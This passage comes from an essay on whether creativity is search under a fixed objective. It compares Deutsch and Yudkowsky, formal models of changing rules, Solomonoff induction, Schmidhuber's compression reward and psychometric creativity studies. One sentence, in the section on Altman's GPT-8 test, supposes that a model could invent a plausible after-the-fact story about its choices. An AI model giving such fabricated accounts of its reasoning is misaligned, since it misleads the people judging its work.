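Another reply is to use a method called universal induction, which puts every hypothesis that a computer program could express on the list from the start. *misc raw responses to a tract of Critical Rationalism*, a post on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, argues that this method answers many of Deutsch's objections and that he does not seem to have absorbed it. A commenter whom Deutsch had mentored answered that they were familiar with universal induction, and that several attempts to get clear replies from LessWrong to their criticisms of induction had failed.

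Some statisticians think the quarrel between followers of Bayes and Popper is out of date. Gelman (2015), in *Gathering of philosophers and physicists unaware of modern reconciliation of Bayes and Popper*, complained that people at one conference did not know this. These statisticians use Bayes' theorem to fit a model, then check whether the fitted model could plausibly have produced the data, and look for a better one if it could not. This is fairly close to Popper's conjecture and criticism, and somebody still has to think of the next model.

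Deutsch is right about what the theorem does not do, but this only slightly weakens the claim that creativity is optimisation. Yudkowsky builds his philosophy of science on Bayesian foundations in *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, but any search needs a way to produce candidates as well as judge them. Guesswork could produce the candidates while a fixed goal judged them.

### No criterion of truth

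Deutsch next argues, following Popper, that there is no criterion of truth, or even of probable truth, especially for explanations. Newton's theory of gravity passed almost every test for two centuries and still turned out to be wrong. If people cannot recognise the truth when they have it, they cannot score their ideas by whether they are true.

Deutsch argues against using probability as the substitute, because scientists don't want the most probable theories. Quantum theory and general relativity contradict each other, so the probability that both are exactly true is zero, yet physicists would be much worse off without either. The statement that at least one of them is false is certain, but it explains nothing. A Bayesian can answer that physicists should give a high probability to a different statement, that each theory is nearly right under certain conditions. Deutsch would rather do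 without such probabilities, and *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory* (Deutsch, 2016) sets out a version of Popper's method with everything probabilistic removed.

He also relies on a proof that Popper and David Miller published in the 1980s. They split a theory h into the statements "h or e" and "h or not-e", where e is the evidence, and together these say exactly what h says. The evidence implies "h or e", so they took "h or not-e" to be the part of the theory that goes beyond the evidence. Its probability changes by

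P(h or not-e | e) − P(h or not-e) = −(1 − P(h | e)) × (1 − P(e))

The right-hand side can never be positive. Suppose someone draws one card from each of two ordinary packs. Let h be "both cards are red" and e be "the first card is red". Seeing that the first card is red raises the probability of h from 25% to 50%, but lowers the probability of "h or not-e" from 75% to 50%. Deutsch concludes that evidence never supports the part of a theory that the evidence does not already imply.

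The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on how one splits the theory. Most people would say that the part of h that goes beyond the evidence is "the second card is red". In this example, the probability of that part stays at 50%. If both cards came from one pack that had an even chance of being entirely red, seeing a red first card would raise the probability from 75% to about 83%. So the proof does not rule out evidence supporting a prediction about something unseen.

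Deutsch seems to have a criterion, since he prefers explanations that are hard to vary. When Walker asked by what standard they are hard to vary, he answered that people have refuted the rival explanations and argued away the assumptions behind them. Someone could rescue the flat-Earth theory by supposing that light bends in a way that makes the Earth look round, but that would spoil many other explanations that the theory does not replace. So the standard depends on which rivals people have thought of and what else they know, and nobody in 1800 could have written it down as a formula for scoring the theories of 1900.

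Criticism can therefore work without a scoring rule, up to a point. An engineer who thinks of making aircraft wings out of paper can reject the idea by finding one fatal fault, without scoring the design. But several ideas usually survive criticism, and people have time to work on only a few, so they need at least a rough sense of which are promising.

Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation also needs only a ranking, not scores, but criticism may not supply a complete ranking. Quantum theory and general relativity each succeed where the other has trouble, and it is not obvious that either ranks above the other. Yudkowsky could reply that people rank whole states of knowledge, and that a physicist would rather have both theories than one. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the ranking less like anything a scientist consults when deciding what to try next.

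The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *Is there a tension between creativity and accuracy?* that the behaviour that makes people most accurate differs from the behaviour that makes them most creative, and that many important truths come from very irrational people. Julia Galef agrees that people should try more crazy ideas, but doubts that being rational makes this harder. Her position seems consistent, because someone who wants the truth can have good reasons to spend a year on an idea that is probably false. Nielsen's point is still an argument against scoring each idea by how likely it is to be true and always working on the likeliest.

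### Objectives made during the search

Deutsch challenges optimisation most directly when he claims that objectives are ideas like any others, which people invent and improve as they search. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he says that moral knowledge, "knowledge about what to want", will always contain errors to correct. He also describes an artist who sees something in a half-finished work and wants to bring it out. The artist could not have aimed at it before starting, because the work that suggested it did not yet exist.

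According to the passages in *Resonant Thoughts*, however, Deutsch believes that beauty is objective, and that Beethoven agonised through change after change to meet a very demanding standard. That sounds rather like hitting a small target, but Deutsch's view requires only that Beethoven did not already have the standard in a usable form, and had to discover it through the work of meeting it.

Deutsch contrasts an AGI with a chess program. A chess position has a finite tree of possible continuations, and the program searches for one that leads to checkmate or, failing that, a draw. The tree is far too big to search in full, so programmers since Alan Turing in 1948 have increasingly narrowed the search to branches likely to lead to that goal. An AGI could also learn to win, but it could refuse to play, choose the most interesting continuation over the winning one, or invent another game. Deutsch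 thinks chess programs play well because their programmers have excluded such thoughts by design.

This describes the difference between a player and a chess program well, but it proves less about creativity than he suggests. A brilliant queen sacrifice is a new way to pursue the usual goal of winning, and a fixed goal does not prevent a program from finding one. The example applies better to inventing chess than to playing it.

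Deutsch argues that programmers who want an AGI will have to give up defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. In the full version of his 2012 essay, quoted in a LessWrong thread called *Creative blocks*, he wrote that nobody can specify the ability to create new explanations the way people specify other attributes of programs. Suppose programmers wanted a program to explain dark matter, the unseen material that seems to hold galaxies together. If they gave it a list of acceptable explanations, none would be new, because the programmers would have had to create them first.

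One reader replied that the programmers don't need the list, because the program could generate hypotheses at random, work out what each implies and check it against the data. Another answered that trying every possible hypothesis would never work in practice, and that a program improving its guesses step by step would need some way to tell which failed guesses were closer to success.

The first reader is right that a test can recognise an answer without containing it. A computer can check a proof that its programmer could never have found, and AI systems have used such checks to prove theorems. Explanations are harder to test, because many bad ones fit the data, and telling a good one from an arbitrary one takes much of the understanding that the programmers hoped to create. Deutsch's argument therefore seems to work for explanations, where nobody has a quick and reliable test, and to fail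 for mathematics once somebody has stated what to prove.

Human evolution is a more serious difficulty for Deutsch. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, a very simple criterion, yet it produced minds that choose their own goals. A system's goals can therefore differ from the criterion that shaped it. Deutsch comes close to conceding this when he considers evolving AGIs from ape-like programs in a virtual environment. He objects that success would involve vast suffering, not that the experiment would be bound to fail.

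Deutsch also argues from prehistory that reward and punishment damage creativity. Humans had the brains to innovate for hundreds of thousands of years, yet hardly anything changed in a typical lifetime. In his view, creativity evolved because it helped people acquire their culture's knowledge, and those cultures then trained children so thoroughly to seek rewards and avoid punishments that nobody aspired to anything new. This is speculative, since he infers that training largely from the lack of progress. The science writer Matt Ridley emphasises population size instead. Deutsch agrees that it matters but doubts it was ever the biggest factor, pointing to how much ancient Athens achieved compared with the rest of the world.

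### Where Deutsch and Yudkowsky differ

Deutsch and Yudkowsky agree on more than their followers' arguments suggest. Both think that thought is computation, and that it searches a space of ideas too large to go through one by one. Neither thinks randomness makes a mind creative. Yudkowsky gives the example of a chess machine that plays random moves and loses, and Deutsch remarks that an AGI with a random number generator would still be an AGI if someone replaced the generator with a predictable substitute.

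Yudkowsky and Deutsch disagree about whether a fixed criterion must govern the search. Yudkowsky thinks one must, because otherwise no change of aims could count as progress. Deutsch thinks criteria at every level are open to revision.

Yudkowsky and Deutsch therefore expect different things from a creative agent. Yudkowsky predicts that Kasparov will win, even though he can't predict Kasparov's moves. Deutsch thinks people can't predict the result either when new knowledge matters. As he told Walker, a forecaster in 1900 could not have accounted for nuclear power, because scientists had only just discovered radioactivity and nobody knew it could supply energy. A forecaster who had somehow learned about nuclear power might have predicted that it would largely replace fossil fuels. But that forecaster would not have known that what people wanted would change, as an environmental movement turned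 them against nuclear power.

According to *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, Deutsch made a related argument in a talk to the Oxford Transhumanists: people cannot apply expected utility to the future because they do not know the possible outcomes or what options they will have. Yudkowsky's measure also needs a set of outcomes to rank. In principle, that set could be every possible arrangement of matter, which would include nuclear power stations, but an inventor choosing what to work on has no such list.

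Each man's view fits some cases much better than the other's. Kasparov's goal of winning stayed the same throughout the game, so a prediction based on it works well. Over a century of physics or music, people's aims change along with their ideas, so a forecaster who knew only their original aims would do badly.

### Reasons for changing a goal

If someone revises a goal for no reason, the change is drift and shouldn't be called progress. If they have a reason, it looks like a higher goal, and we can ask whether they would have a reason for revising that one too. Either these questions go on forever or they end at a goal that nobody revises, which would be Yudkowsky's standing criterion.

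Deutsch can avoid this difficulty because of how he defines a problem. When an idea and a criterion conflict, people can give up either one, so criteria have no permanent authority over the ideas they are used to judge. For example, a composer may want to please a congregation, obey the rules of harmony and express her grief. She breaks the rules because they hinder her from expressing the grief. Later she decides that the grief was self-indulgent and did nothing for the congregation. Later still, she decides because of the music she discovered by breaking the rules that she should educate the congregation's taste instead of pleasing it. She has now given up all three of her original aims, each for a reason.

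The argument for a standing criterion therefore has a gap. Even if every change of goal is judged by some standard, the same standard need not apply to every change, just as people all have mothers without all having the same mother.

Yudkowsky could still say that something in the composer's brain settles these conflicts, and that this is the standing criterion. Deutsch accepts that her thinking is computation, so he has to accept that some fixed rules determine it. But fixed rules can determine what happens next without ranking outcomes, as they do in a pocket calculator. To show that the composer's rules amount to a goal, one would have to say which outcomes they favour and show that she tends to reach them from many different starting points.

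It is also too easy to find a goal that fits, as it was with the jumbled coin flips, because one can always give a score of 1 to exactly what a person did and 0 to everything else. The standing criterion has content only if, like the desire to travel, it can be stated briefly and predicts which new ideas people will accept.

The quest for good explanations could be the standing goal that Deutsch says does not exist. A LessWrong post, *Book Review*, quotes his thesis that all progress has resulted from this single activity. People with that goal should give up explanations that they could adjust to fit anything, but knowing their goal gives little idea of which explanation they will accept. Deutsch also treats the method itself as open to revision, as his changes to Popper's theory of testing show. Another LessWrong post, *reply to benelliott about Popper issues*, discusses whether someone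 could start from Popper's method, criticise it, and replace it with Bayes' theorem. If the method allows that, it has no fixed content that could serve as an objective; otherwise, at least one standard is permanent.

Yudkowsky therefore has the better argument about single projects with a settled purpose. When the purposes themselves change, his claim that a criterion must exist is either unproven or too weak to be informative. But Deutsch has not shown that a system with a fixed goal could never make such changes as a means to that goal.

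Deutsch also doesn't say how the guessing works. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he proposes the test that gives the website page *If you can't program it, you haven't understood it* (2024) its title. Newell and Simon set themselves much the same standard. The page also quotes Deutsch's admission that nobody understands how creativity works, so by his own test he has not explained it. When a LessWrong reader said that creativity is just search, another replied that this was like saying dark matter is just physics. Both have a point, because creativity may well be just search, but knowing that would leave nearly everything about it to find out.

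### What would convince him about AI

Deutsch calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that anyone can, and expects an AGI to be one too. He reasons that any general-purpose computer can carry out the computations of any other, given enough time and memory. Commenters on *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* objected that computing something is different from understanding it. One said that with endless paper and time he could probably work out an enormous value of a mathematical function by hand without understanding the result. Another pointed out that human memory is finite, which may put some ideas permanently out of reach.

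Deutsch distinguishes sharply between AGI and the AI that companies build. According to Siskin's summary in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, he said at a talk in Cambridge that progress in AI is not progress in AGI, and that the two are opposites as computer programs. The summary of his 2025 podcast interview on Sana's *David Deutsch* page also draws this distinction, contrasting genuine understanding with pattern matching.

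But Deutsch accepts that an AI could change his mind. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him to imagine that a future model called GPT-8 had worked out a theory of quantum gravity, reconciling quantum theory with general relativity, and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. He thinks people show their general intelligence through their stories, because human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations and only secondarily about acting on them.

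The solution alone would presumably not be enough for Deutsch. AI systems have already proved famous conjectures, but people had posed those problems long before. Passing Altman's test would also be a problem for part of Deutsch's argument. If programmers had trained GPT-8 to meet testable objectives, he would have to accept that their method can produce a general thinker, even if the thinker then went beyond those objectives.

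The story is the weaker part of the test. A model could invent a plausible reason for its choice afterwards, as people sometimes do, so a judge would need a record of which other problems the model had considered and why it dropped them. An honest story might also have gaps, as Simon's account of his own discovery did, so gaps alone would not show that the model had not been thinking.

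## Formal models of changing the rules

Leaving a system of rules might just be searching a larger system. If every set of concepts and rules is an item in a larger collection, a person who gives up one set for another has only moved within that collection. Several computer scientists have tried to find out whether this is right by defining exactly what the system is and what leaving it would involve.

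### Exploring the space of rules

Most formal models of changing the rules build on Geraint Wiggins's *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (2006), which tried to make Boden's conceptual spaces precise. Wiggins starts with a universe, U, which contains every possible concept, including half-finished ones and an empty one to begin from. The rules R pick out the part of U that makes up a conceptual space, such as everything that counts as a sonnet. The rules T determine how a creator gets from the ideas they already have to the next ones. The rules E score how good an idea is.

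Wiggins separates R from T, which Boden had not done, because people can share a style and still work differently. An expert organist and a beginning student may both follow the rules of Bach's chorale harmony, but only the organist can harmonise a new tune convincingly at first sight. They have the same R and different Ts. A fine harmonisation could obey all the rules and still be one that the student's habits would never produce. To reach it, the student has to change T, whereas Kekulé changed R when he allowed carbon atoms to form rings.

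Wiggins points out that chemists judged Kekulé's ring by how well it explained the chemical data, which is how they had judged the chains. Kekulé therefore did not change E, and one of Boden's favourite examples of transformation took place under a fixed standard, as Yudkowsky would expect.

Wiggins then treats the rules as things to search for. Strings of symbols can represent sets of rules, and the possible strings form a space of their own. A creator could explore that space with a second R, T and E that apply to rules instead of sonnets or molecules. Wiggins concludes that transformation is exploration of the space of rules. In his simplest version, a rule change is good if it allows at least one new concept that is valuable under the original E.

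T sometimes leads a creator outside the space, as when a composer's habits produce a chord that the style forbids. If listeners like some of these accidents, the composer has evidence about how to widen R. Wiggins thinks that a creator must be in some sense aware of the rules to transform them, and he calls a happy accident "serendipitous" instead. This requirement would exclude natural selection, which Boden is willing to call creative.

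The model leaves out the kind of change Deutsch cares about most, because E stays the same throughout. Wiggins left how new ideas might change E for later work. Ritchie's *A closer look at creativity as search* gives a tidier version in which the upper level can replace the values as well as the rules and the search method. But the upper level needs its own values to choose between the replacements, and these values stay fixed unless somebody adds a third level. The composer who gave up each of her aims because of another would need either an endless stack of levels or a single level whose standards could override one another. Neither model describes the second arrangement, though the mathematics allows it.

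Wiggins also doubts that transformation always matters more than exploration. A change to R might add only one dull concept, while a very rare find within the old rules could be magnificent. *Transformational Creativity in Science* (2025) compares rule changes by drawing a science as a graph, with arrows from each axiom to the rules that depend on it. The paper includes a proof that changes to axioms have the most transformative potential. In geometry, the theorem that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees depends on Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, so dropping the axiom also removes the theorem and whatever depends on it. Transformative potential measures how much could change, not whether the change would be an improvement, and most ways of altering an axiom presumably make a theory worse.

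Luke and Cronin, in *Transformation Is All You Need*, doubt that creative people are breaking rules. They think Kekulé was unlikely to see the ring because it was so unusual, not because a rule forbade it. They drop R and describe a creator by how likely they are to reach each new idea from the ideas they already have. Transforming the space means changing those probabilities, which happens in everyday life, for instance when a golf teacher tells a pupil to hold the club like a bird. This is very close to Yudkowsky's search ordering, with transformation changing the order. Luke and Cronin expect the search for a better order to be much slower than ordinary search. They also admit that machines may need transformation less, if people use it mainly to get around biases and a small working memory.

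### Sampling new rules

Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani (2025), in *Universe of Thoughts*, turned the search for rules into a procedure for large language models, which are AI systems that generate text using patterns learned from a great deal of other text. A problem P comes with requirements H, which must stay, and assumptions R, which can go. The model first proposes new assumptions R′ and then a solution s that fits them:

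p(R′ | P, H, R) × p(s | P, H, R′)

The product describes two stages of work, not the exact probability of getting s. The procedure discards any rule change that removes the problem or what made it hard.

They tried this with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on two design tasks: controlling traffic on a one-lane bridge and setting an electricity tariff to reduce peak demand. Changing the rules worked better than the other methods on both. But on 100 tasks that asked a smaller model for scientific hypotheses, the best of seven methods kept the rules fixed and made small changes to earlier answers. It won 32.7% of its paired comparisons, against 25.5% for the next best. The design results are modest evidence, since each method gave only ten answers per task. The failures may be more informative, because the model sometimes proposed a meaningful rule change but did not carry its consequences through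 to the final answer.

A toy example with invented numbers shows what the second level can do and what it costs. Suppose a problem has a solution that the old rules forbid, so a searcher who keeps to them has a probability of 0 of finding it. One rule change in 1,000 would permit the solution. Under a helpful rule change, one attempt in 50 succeeds. If the searcher draws a new rule change and makes one attempt under it, the chance of success is

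1/1,000 × 1/50 = 1/50,000

so the search takes about 50,000 tries on average. That is a lot, but without changing the rules the searcher would never succeed.

The length of the search depends heavily on whether the searcher can recognise a good rule change before solving the problem with it. A searcher who can do this tries about 1,000 rule changes to find a helpful one and then makes about 50 attempts at the problem. That takes about 1,050 steps, compared with an average of 50,000 without this ability. Simon's account of scientific discovery left the ability unexplained. If the solution needs two rule changes that help only in combination, the average rises from 50,000 tries to 50 million.

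Learning a new set of rules also takes time, so a scientist will want to make more than one attempt under each. With 50 attempts before giving up on a rule change, the searcher in the example would go through about 1,600 rule changes instead of 50,000, but would need up to 80,000 attempts at a solution. This is worthwhile if a new set of rules takes a year to learn and an attempt takes a day. However, the searcher would drop more than a third of the helpful rule changes too early, because 50 attempts with a 1 in 50 chance of success each will all fail 36% of the time.

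Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, argue that systems built on language models cannot yet make this sort of change, because they choose every step by predicting what is likely according to a model of human language. They accept that such systems can work between the examples they have seen, or beyond them in the same directions, but not that they can add or remove a dimension. This seems too strong as an argument about what is possible in principle. A standard language model gives every string of words some probability above zero, unless its users cut off the unlikely ones. A model trained only on chemistry from before Kekulé would presumably give "the carbon atoms form a ring" a low probability, but could still produce it. Experiments would be needed to determine how low that probability is.

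### A list of every computable theory

An idea can be possible but too improbable to find in practice. Ventura and Brown (2024), in *Creativity as Search for Small, Interesting Programs*, calculate how often random typing would produce English words. Of the 17,576 possible three-letter strings, 1,340 are words in the Scrabble dictionary, so three random letters would form a word 7.6% of the time. The Library of Babel, from a story by Jorge Luis Borges, holds every possible 410-page book. Ventura and Brown roughly estimate that the share of its books containing only English words, in any order, is 10^(−655,980). They suggest that creators should search for short programs that produce interesting works, because there are far fewer short programs than long books.

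Universal induction, which came up as a reply to Deutsch, does this for theories. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed it in the 1960s. It starts with every program that could generate a stream of observations, written as 0s and 1s, and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^(−n). The predicted probability of some observations x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x. When a new observation arrives, the method strikes off the programs that got it wrong and uses the rest to predict the next one.

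The method learns surprisingly fast, if we count observations and ignore computing time. Suppose the shortest program that generates the observations has 10,000 bits. The method makes a mistake when it gives the digit that actually comes next less than a 50% chance. The total weight of the surviving programs starts at no more than 1 and falls by more than half with every mistake. The correct program always survives, and its weight is 2^(−10,000), so the total never falls below that. The method therefore makes at most 10,000 mistakes, even if the observations go on forever.

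If a computer can calculate the predictions of general relativity, then the theory was already on Solomonoff's list in Newton's day, along with every computable theory that nobody has thought of yet. A paradigm shift would only move weight from some programs to others. This settles the question of reach for anything computable, because one fixed system can contain all of it. Deutsch agrees that thought is computation, so he can't argue that human ideas lie outside the list. But he can fairly object that the method produces only predictions from a weighted set of programs, without giving anyone an explanation.

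Universal induction gives no way to find a theory in a reasonable time. No computer can carry it out exactly, because no general procedure can determine whether a program that has produced nothing so far ever will. The computer scientist Leonid Levin devised a version that can run on problems whose answers a computer can check. It runs all programs in parallel and halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. To find a 100-bit program, about as much information as twelve typed characters, it could need 2^100, or about 10^30, times as long as that program takes to run. A computer doing a billion billion steps per second would need about 40,000 years, even if the program took a single step.

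New concepts can make a theory faster to find, although they do not change which theories are on the list. The length of a program depends on the language, and a language with a short command for "curved space" would make general relativity much shorter to write. Switching to a different general-purpose language changes the length of any program by at most a fixed number of bits, so the list still contains the same theories. But each bit saved halves the search time, so a new concept that shortened a theory by 30 bits would let Levin's method find it about a billion times sooner. People who say that Einstein needed new concepts and people who say that he was searching a fixed space could therefore both be right. Someone still has to find the concept, and that search also takes time.

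### No order is best for every problem

No search order is best for every objective. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible objective on a finite set of candidates, provided they never check the same candidate twice.

Suppose an engineer has three untested designs, A, B and C, each of which either works or doesn't, and all eight possible combinations are equally likely. If A fails, four combinations remain, and B works in two of them, so the engineer has learned nothing about B. Every order of testing is therefore equally good. The theorem also applies to methods that change their own rules, because they are still search methods.

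The theorem implies that anyone who reliably beats chance is using some regularity in the problem. An inventor with a gift for looking in the right places must have learned or inherited something about which places tend to be right. The theorem does not show that general intelligence is impossible, or that no search method is really better than another, though people sometimes conclude this. It averages over all possible objectives, and nearly all of them have no pattern, like a table of random numbers, whereas similar aeroplanes usually fly about equally well. Solomonoff's method gives more weight to patterned worlds than to patternless ones, so the theorem does not apply to it.

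### Rewarding compression

Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher who began publishing on artificial curiosity around 1990, proposed an objective that would lead a machine to look for regularities without anyone telling it which ones. The machine keeps a record of everything it observes and tries to store the record in as few bits as possible. Its reward is the improvement:

reward = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

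Suppose an astronomer has a million bits of planetary positions. She discovers that the orbits are ellipses and can now reproduce the positions from 50,000 bits of formulas and corrections. Her reward is the 950,000 bits saved. The next night's positions fit the same ellipses, so they earn her almost nothing. Television static earns nothing because it cannot be stored in fewer bits. A machine with this objective would stop seeking both data it can already compress and data it cannot learn to compress. Schmidhuber uses the same idea to explain art, music and jokes.

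This case is awkward for Deutsch. The machine's objective never changes, but what it tries to observe next changes with every discovery, and its programmers could not have listed those targets in advance. So people who invent new aims as they go may still have a fixed objective.

It is less clear that compression is the right objective. The reward depends on how many bits a discovery saves, not on its importance, so finding a pattern in a neighbour's wallpaper could earn the same reward as finding a law of physics. The pattern also has to be new only to the machine, which makes this a theory of what Boden calls psychological creativity. And a good theory may need more bits than its rival while it is still clumsy and full of exceptions. Schmidhuber's machine tries to maximise its total future reward, so it could accept a temporary loss, but only if it could predict that the theory would improve.

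### Scoring the product

Other formulas score a finished idea and ignore how anyone found it. Simonton, who had earlier multiplied novelty, utility and surprise, later replaced these with three quantities that each run from 0 to 1:

c = u × (1 − p) × (1 − v)

Here u is how useful the idea turns out to be, p is the probability that the person would have proposed it, and v is how much they already knew about its usefulness. A surgeon who chooses a rare technique because she knows it works would score 0, since v is 1. That seems right, because she is applying her expertise rather than inventing something.

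If surprise is instead a change in how useful people judge an idea to be, as in the definition from the first section, the formula becomes usefulness times learning. Learning is the information judges gain when they update their beliefs about the idea's usefulness. Suppose they expect a usefulness of 0, give or take 1, and tests then show it to be 3, give or take 1. With bell-shaped uncertainty, they learn about 6.5 bits. If they had started less confident, at 0 give or take 3, they would have learned only about 1.7 bits. Useful ideas that experts had firmly dismissed, such as Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, therefore score highest. However, a lucky guess scores the same as a brilliant inference, whereas Simonton's p depends on the person who had the idea.

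Both formulas multiply their terms, as Simonton's earlier one does. In their tests, however, Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani average novelty and utility, so a useless answer could still get half the maximum score, although they report feasibility separately.

Neither product gives a bonus for breaking the rules. In Simonton's formula, an idea with a probability of 1 in 50,000 gets 0.99998 for (1 − p), and an idea with a probability of 0 gets 1. But Yudkowsky's logarithms give the first idea 15.6 bits of surprise and the second infinitely many. An infinite score is not much use for describing Kekulé, who did think of the ring. Anyone who had given him a probability of 0 of doing so was wrong, which is a good reason to describe such ideas as very unlikely, as Luke and Cronin do, rather than forbidden, as Wiggins does.

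### Uses for a screwdriver

All these models assume a set of possibilities, such as Wiggins's universe of concepts, Solomonoff's programs or the outcomes Yudkowsky ranks. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and the computer scientist Andrea Roli argue that in important cases nobody can state the possibilities in advance. If they are right, it makes no sense to call creativity in those cases a search through possibilities.

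*A third transition in science?* (2023) asks how many uses a screwdriver has in London on a particular day. It can drive a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door shut. Someone could tie it to a stick to spear fish, or rent the spear to local fishermen for 5% of the catch. In *The World Is Not a Theorem*, Kauffman and Roli (2021) make the same argument about an engine block, which can power a car, serve as a tractor chassis or crack coconuts on its corners. Knowing that the block makes a good paperweight does not let anyone deduce that it can crack coconuts. The uses also have no natural order, so nobody can work through them in sequence. Kauffman and Roli conclude that set theory cannot describe how new uses emerge, in technology or in evolution, where a protein that conducts electrons may also turn out to bear a load. They call this a conceptual demonstration, not a mathematical proof.

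Kauffman's *Innovation and The Evolution of the Economic Web* (2019) adds the story of a man in a tiny Tokyo flat who copied his books with his iPhone and sold the originals to make room for his baby. He then realised he could do the same for other crowded families and take a share of the sales. Kauffman claims that no algorithm can list all the uses of a screwdriver, and presumably he would say the same of a phone.

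Taken literally, that claim is wrong for any use that people can put into words. Without deducing one use from another, a simple program can print every finite string of English letters, including "tie it to a stick and spear a fish". It can't tell which strings describe uses that work, but testing them is a separate problem from listing them. Kauffman and Roli could answer that a sentence about copying books with an iPhone would have meant nothing in 1800. A longer string could explain phones and cameras first, but every extra letter multiplies the number of strings to get through, so the difficulty becomes how long the listing takes.

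Palessandro (2026), in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, gives a more careful reply. He treats a description of a system as a choice of which exact states to group together. A thermometer, for instance, groups together all the arrangements of molecules that have the same temperature. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways, and any finite number of states in a finite number of ways, so in principle someone could list every possible description of a finite system. If the system also follows fixed, known rules, it must eventually repeat itself, so one could find out which descriptions will ever be needed.

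An infinite system can have more groupings than even an endless list could hold. But most of them have no physical meaning, so it may still be possible to list all the useful ones.

Palessandro then constructs a case that partly vindicates Kauffman and Roli. It has an endless row of numbered switches and a display that can copy one switch at a time. A computer runs every possible program in parallel, and when program n stops, the display copies switch n. Predicting the display therefore requires knowing the position of switch n only if program n eventually stops. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for every program. So all the variables that could ever matter are listed from the start, but no algorithm can determine, for each one, whether it ever will matter. An observer who waits long enough will see any switch that becomes important, but in general can't be sure that a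 given switch never will.

This supports a weaker claim than the original, which is that people may be unable to work out which possibilities will matter even if all of them are on a list. That makes it hard to rank outcomes in advance, because the value of having a fishing spear to rent out, for example, depends on whether there will be fishermen. It is much less of a problem for a searcher who tries things and judges them as they come up.

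Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, use the distinction to separate machines from artists. They maintain that current AI systems are unpredictable but that their possibilities, unlike those of evolution and some human art, can be stated in advance. Palessandro's result for finite systems makes this hard to defend as a difference in principle. If a brain and its surroundings are finite and follow fixed rules, someone could in principle list their possibilities too, and the list would be just as useless in practice. A real difference between people and machines would have to be in the order in which they try things, the resources each attempt takes, or how well they recognise a good idea.

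## Studies of people: test scores and insight problems

If creativity were a separate faculty, we might expect some people to be very creative without being especially intelligent. Psychologists have looked for such people since the 1960s by comparing people's scores on creativity tests and intelligence tests. They have also watched people solve puzzles that seem to need a sudden change of view, to find out whether they do this by the search that Newell and Simon described or in some other way. In nearly all of this work, intelligence means g or the narrower abilities below it.

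### Listing uses for a brick

Most of these creativity tests measure divergent thinking, or producing many different answers to an open question. In the most popular test, the Alternate Uses Task, people list uses for an everyday object such as a brick, usually within a few minutes. In other tasks, people suggest what a squiggle could represent or what two objects have in common. Researchers now give some of these tasks to language models.

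*Unravelling the tapestry*, a cross-cultural study from 2025, lists the four usual scores as fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. Suppose someone answers "build a wall, build a house, build a chimney, grind it up to make paint". Their fluency is 4, because they gave four answers. Their flexibility is about 2, because three of the answers are building projects. Only the paint would earn much for originality, and none of the answers has enough detail to score well on elaboration.

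Originality is the hardest to score. Researchers used to give a point for each answer that nobody else in the sample gave, but this rewards people for writing more. If each answer has a 5% chance of being unique, someone who gives 20 answers can expect one point and someone who gives 5 can expect a quarter of a point. An answer is also less likely to be unique in a larger sample, and a senseless answer can be unique. Many researchers now have judges rate the answers, though some judges look for cleverness and others for unusualness.

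Fluency is easy to count but leaves out most of what the standard definition of creativity requires. For example, a long list of building projects is useful but not new.

### How closely the scores agree

In 2005 the psychologist Kyung Hee Kim combined 21 studies with a total of 45,880 participants, according to the IQ-test company Riot IQ (2026). The average correlation between intelligence and creativity scores was .17, on a scale from −1 to 1. Squaring that correlation shows that only about 3% of the variation in one score goes with variation in the other.

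Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking*, analysed 849 correlations from 112 studies with 34,610 participants, and the average rose to .25. Most of the studies were newer than Kim's analysis, but the newer ones did not show a stronger link. Nearly all of the increase came from correcting for measurement error, using the formula

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

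A test with perfectly consistent scores has a reliability of 1. Reliability averaged .78 for the divergent thinking tests and .79 for the intelligence tests. Correcting for this unreliability raises an observed correlation of .19 to .19 / √(.78 × .79), or about .24.

The correlation between IQ and divergent thinking is still weak. If it is .25, people with an IQ of 115, which is higher than about 84% of the population, will typically score higher than about 60% of people on tests of divergent thinking.

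The correlation also varies a lot around this average, depending on how creativity is tested and scored. It was .20 when researchers only counted answers, and reached .31 to .37 under conditions that included an exam-like setting, instructions to be creative and scores for originality. Researchers asked for as many answers as possible in fifty-nine studies and for creative or original ones in only fourteen, so the usual method probably understates how much intelligence helps people have original ideas. A possible explanation comes from one study that Gerwig and colleagues review, in which people who were good at suppressing irrelevant thoughts gave more answers in more categories, but intelligence predicted how original the answers were.

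When researchers presented the tests as games without a time limit, the correlation between creativity and intelligence scores became too small to distinguish from zero. Perhaps relaxed people show creativity that depends little on intelligence, and exam conditions raise the correlation because some people are good at exams. Or perhaps people playing a game don't all try hard, so their scores mostly reflect effort. These explanations have opposite implications for whether creativity is separate from intelligence, and Gerwig and colleagues do not settle which is right.

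### What else could keep the correlation low

Some intelligence tests measure reasoning about unfamiliar problems and others measure acquired knowledge. Scores on these two kinds of test correlate at about .60 to .70, much more strongly than either does with divergent thinking. This gap is probably the best argument in these data for treating divergent thinking as a distinct ability, but a low correlation can arise in several ways even if it isn't one.

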